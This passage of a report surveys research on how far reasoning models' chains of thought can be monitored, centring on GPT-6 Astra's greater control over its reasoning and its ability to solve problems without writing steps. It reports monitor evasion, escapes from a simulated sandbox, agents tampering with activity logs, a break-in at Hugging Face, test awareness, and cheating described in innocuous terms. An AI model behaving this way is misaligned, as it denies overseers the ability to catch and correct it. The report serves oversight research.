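They also had separately trained copies of the same model read one another's traces. Copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at this after reward training than after imitation training, which suggests that each copy had developed its own peculiarities. A developer therefore can't assume that a second copy of a model will interpret the first copy's traces correctly.

### Ordinary words with missing steps

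Text can be hard to follow even when every word is familiar. Programmers have nicknamed the compressed style of Claude and other coding agents "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, newcomers find this style surprisingly difficult, though people get used to it. Claudish appears in what users see, so it is weak evidence about a model's hidden reasoning, but it does show that a model family with legible traces can still write text that assumes more knowledge than its readers have.

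GPT-4o's legibility scores are a poor test for this problem, since a capable grader can fill in a missing step without noticing the gap. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) instead tested whether a weaker model could use a strong model's trace. They gave the weaker model the question and the first few per cent of the strong model's steps, had it finish the problem, and repeated this with more and more of the trace. They call its average accuracy across all these trace lengths transfer utility.

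For example, if a weak model fails after seeing a quarter of a trace but succeeds after seeing half, three-quarters and all of it, the transfer utility over those four cuts is 0.75. In the problem about John's three books, a trace that gives the total of 1,200 pages early leaves the weak model with one easy division. A trace that goes straight to "at his pace, this takes 60 days" is fluent and correct, but doesn't help the weak model until the answer appears.

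The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers measured transfer only on problems that all the strong models had solved. Results for some of the models were:

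| Model | Average accuracy | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |

More accurate models tended to write traces that helped weak models less, but only loosely (correlation −0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also the most helpful. Longer traces generally helped more, though length didn't explain the link between accuracy and helpfulness. The ranking stayed similar when the researchers ignored the parts of traces where the right answer had already appeared, so the weak models weren't just copying it.

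R1 and QwQ, which scored badly in Jose's experiment, ranked third and fourth here. Faulty hosting may explain some of the difference for R1, but the two studies also measured different things. A long trace with some odd or repetitive passages can still contain steps that a weak reader needs and that a concise trace might omit.

Roytburg and colleagues then had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct. On competition maths, when a weak monitor flagged a trace as wrong, it was more often right if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had inserted and 0.87 for natural mistakes. On natural mistakes, Phi-3-Mini did worse at checking GPT-OSS-120B (F1 of 0.47) than at checking the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B (0.63). F1 combines how many errors a monitor catches with how often its flags are right.

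This link disappeared on the science questions once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the weak monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts. The researchers included no human readers and used the monitors to detect wrong answers rather than deception. They also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose developers provide only summaries of the reasoning.

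## What developers and governments have measured in frontier models

Outsiders depend on developers and government testers with early access for evidence about how easy the strongest models are to monitor. That evidence was fairly reassuring at the end of 2025 and much less reassuring a year later.

### Reading the reasoning worked better than watching the actions

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues used the three types of evaluation described earlier to test OpenAI's reasoning models and three models from other developers. Their suite contains 13 evaluations with 24 environments. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Monitors still had weak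 spots, and did very badly on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

The researchers also tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It rose early in training and then stayed about the same. OpenAI warned that two runs are little evidence and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

To study how a model's size affects its monitorability, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training computation differed by up to about a hundred times, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. A developer who planned to run a large model with little reasoning could often run a smaller one with more reasoning instead. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would need more computation to answer each question. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability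 tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Asking the model questions afterwards also helped the monitor. When the researchers asked a model whether it had used a hint, the reasoning it wrote before replying was more useful than the reply.

### Control over the chain of thought

A model could defeat this kind of monitoring if it could choose what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI tested a simple version of that ability in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. A model's CoT controllability is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

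The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model, reinforcement learning on maths cut the score more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

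OpenAI took models' low control over their reasoning as good news, because a model that can't follow an instruction to reason in lowercase probably can't leave a secret plan out of its reasoning either. That inference is uncertain, because following a user's formatting instruction is different from hiding a goal of the model's own. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests cover only a few kinds of control, and said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

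### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' evaluations on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor was a copy of Sol that read only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the reasoning. It also generally scored lower when the monitor read everything, but higher when it read only the actions and outputs. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from December 2025, because OpenAI has since added environments and adopted a new way of filtering noisy results. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced this filtering method in April.

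Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter than Sol's at the same reasoning setting, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. On three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

It remained on two other sets. One used health questions in which the patient offered an opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Macar and colleagues had found the same pattern in smaller models and called it nudged reasoning. Astra's wording was also sometimes vaguer than Sol's. In short traces on impossible programming tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a way of cheating as a normal reorganization of the code, while Sol's described it more openly as getting around the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof that Astra was hiding anything.

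Part of the improvement in action monitoring was real. On two sets of tasks, Astra's final answers more often mentioned using the added material. Other gains came from flaws in the evaluations or from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Astra also had far more control over its reasoning. OpenAI compared traces of similar length, since short ones are easier to control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before its release, measured controllability separately and got higher figures for both models:

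| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Traces that followed the instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written steps (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5, the model before Sol, scored 1.7% on OpenAI's measure. In one example, OpenAI asked the models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol wrote the name William Clark in their reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

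Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, though OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

### How much a model can do without writing

The last row of the table measures no-CoT capability, or what a model can solve without writing any steps. AISI expresses it as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. The 30.9 minutes therefore describes how difficult the problems are, and Astra itself answers almost at once. AISI cautions that the figure could be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

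*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives an independent estimate from a wider range of tasks. The researchers fitted a curve to the model's results. If t is how long a task takes a person, h is the time horizon and s is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

The success rate is 50% when t equals h, the model's horizon. In the main fit, h is 18.7 minutes and s is 0.554. For a task that takes a person 1.5 minutes, the formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%, so the model still fails about a fifth of tasks this short.

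The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary sets of very long tasks. The researchers added these because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 real sets, leaving too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. Without the imaginary sets, the same method gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. When a commenter asked what justified the assumption, one of the researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles and would be very unlikely to solve tasks that take people days. Overall, the researchers judge that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that it would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

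The accuracy figures don't need a fitted curve:

| Task, with no written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science | 64% | 89% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra received a different prompt, with an instruction to answer from immediate recall. This could account for part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%. The gains were uneven, and Astra still failed most of the sudoku and KenKen puzzles.

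The researchers then added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. This raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, even though the numbers were irrelevant to the problems and Astra hadn't written them. The extra tokens evidently let the model do more computation, as filler tokens did for the recent models described earlier.

### What raises these abilities

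OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examined how four parts of a model's development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability:

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| Initial training on text | Models that predict text better can do more without writing |
| Architecture | Some changes let models do more without writing |
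| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text written by models | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

OpenAI measures how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If the text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the perplexity to 2. Perplexity and no-CoT capability are likely linked because people often write down results without showing how they got them. To predict the next word of "John has three 400-page books to write at 20 pages a day, so he will need", a model has to do the arithmetic in its layers.

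draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish both figures. This would be useful because developers try to lower perplexity anyway. If the relationship holds, every improvement in basic training makes the chain of thought a little less necessary.

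OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and controllability "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. Both measure what a model can do. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never try to hide anything. Monitorability also depends on the monitor. Low scores on both measures would not guarantee safety, since training that penalizes bad thoughts can remove evidence from the reasoning trace in other ways. OpenAI still concludes that, together, the measures indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

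### The AI Security Institute's December report

In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026, *Loss of Oversight*). On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on tests of models before their release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

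According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved maths problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 30.9 minutes, but both estimates show a large jump within one generation of models.

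Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested the models only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often a model would leave something out without being told to.

AISI found that monitoring models' actions has also become less effective. It had models try to get out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the environment with the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unnamed developer's newer model, code-named DERWENT, succeeded in 32% of its attempts. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused. Mythos 5.2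 refused in 64% of its runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

This fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. The two organizations tested different models on different tasks, and most of OpenAI's tasks in that comparison gave the model no reason to avoid detection. Action monitoring may therefore be getting easier for ordinary behaviour but harder when a model is trying to avoid detection.

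According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged a problem similar to OpenAI's, which is that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. In testing, that model wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Traces that show this are useful to an overseer, but they also mean that the model's good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

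OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own activity logs and weaken monitoring inside the company, but their reasoning remained transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

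### Readable text helps only while the model needs to write

Korbak and colleagues' strongest argument for monitoring was that models have to use written reasoning to complete a long enough series of dependent steps. The recent measurements suggest that this is still true, but that the series now has to be much longer. Without written steps, most models in early 2026 probably couldn't solve problems that take a person five minutes, while Astra can solve many that take a person several times as long.

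For problems below that threshold, the choice of medium offers an overseer little protection. Requiring a model to reason in clear English would help with a hard problem, but a model that can solve the problem in its layers may write nothing, or write about something unrelated, such as a ceramic mug. A model required to reason in Python could find the answer the same way and write a program that only prints it, as some models did with scheduling puzzles.

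Above the threshold, the text remains informative. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. When Astra worked on maths problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens to solve, a monitor that could see everything always noticed the work. Astra's scores also recover at longer lengths, which supports the same conclusion, although on the health questions even a long trace could leave out what influenced the answer.

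An overseer therefore needs to know which kinds of misbehaviour fall below the threshold. Deliberately answering a test question wrongly takes almost no planning. OpenAI notes that an overseer can't easily tell this from an honest mistake by looking at actions alone, so reading the reasoning would be especially valuable here. A sabotage project lasting several days needs much more planning, but an agent could do some of that planning silently at each step and might store intermediate results in files or code. A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions is more likely to notice this than one that reads only the reasoning.

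### Capability, architecture or training?

The evidence is strongest for capability as a cause. Across many models, those with lower perplexity tend to have greater no-CoT capability, and Astra became less monitorable mostly because it wrote less. OpenAI's 2025 series of models, which shared reinforcement learning data, also suggests that larger models are harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal ability. However, perplexity isn't a separate cause from the others, because developers can lower it with more computation, better data or a better architecture. A correlation with perplexity therefore can't show which of these was responsible.

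Discussion of Astra's architecture has focused on reports that it is a looped model. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't cause the rise in Astra's controllability. That statement doesn't cover how much the architecture contributed to Astra's no-CoT capability, and OpenAI found in its November study that some architectural changes do increase that capability. Extra loops would be expected to produce large gains on tasks with many dependent steps, such as chains of lookups, and Astra did make such gains, but additional ordinary layers might have the same effect. The experiments on small looped models can't show what happened in Astra, because extra loops barely improved those models' accuracy.

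Training is the most likely explanation for Astra's controllability. In Astra, unlike in earlier OpenAI models, control over the reasoning rose especially during reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of what OpenAI found in March with a small model. Length might explain part of the difference, because longer traces are harder to control and reinforcement learning on maths often makes traces longer, whereas Astra's are short. OpenAI says it is still investigating the cause. It also found that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability, possibly because a model that doesn't depend on its text can write it in any form.

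Another possible cause is that graders rewarded or penalized Astra's reasoning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that this did not happen to any significant extent, but outsiders cannot check this. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the same model that differ only in the number of loops, or only in their training data, and publish the results for each.

### Critics and OpenAI's response

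The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) argues that OpenAI is relying on monitors that read models' reasoning, even though OpenAI's own results show that this method is failing. OpenAI used such monitors to investigate a serious incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and it uses similar ones to support its claim that Astra is well aligned. The essay also argues that greater capability explains only part of the decline in monitorability, and it suggests several other possible causes.

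OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defends the release partly by arguing that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If Astra is harder to monitor, some of that difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, so the objection about circular evidence has some merit. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

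But some of the flagged behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, is visible in a model's actions, and Astra's actions were no harder to monitor in OpenAI's ordinary tests. Astra also had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested. So Astra probably behaves better than Sol in this respect. The simulation is much weaker evidence about subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work.

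Readers of the time-horizon estimate disagreed about how much danger it implies. One commenter argued that four minutes of silent thought is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking first steps, and that Astra can repeat such thinking any number of times during a long task. Another replied that even an hour would not be enough to plan something ambitious and evade good monitors if companies are competent, but doubted that they are. Neither commenter can conclude much from the estimate alone, because it comes mostly from short-answer problems and might not apply to planning.

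In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication *Lawfare*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue on accountability grounds that developers must not make AI systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinize.

OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. It says that if future models decline in the same way, it will probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability, and looking for ways to encourage monitorable reasoning without teaching models to hide things. It says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card doesn't specify the limit. OpenAI also has no plans to offer a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. This is a modest safeguard because Astra sometimes writes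 no reasoning even when it can.

Access to the reasoning is a more practical problem. Most outside overseers see summaries of a model's reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in some of its long cybersecurity tests of Astra. AISI could generally understand the raw reasoning, though Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more phrases with unclear meanings.

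### Reading internal activity instead

If a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning, an overseer can try to monitor its internal activity, which OpenAI lists among the alternatives it is studying. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity even when its chain of thought is empty, but the experiments on continuous thoughts showed that this activity is hard to use. Probes needed labelled examples of the behaviour they were meant to detect, and the words researchers decoded from internal vectors didn't reliably explain the answer.
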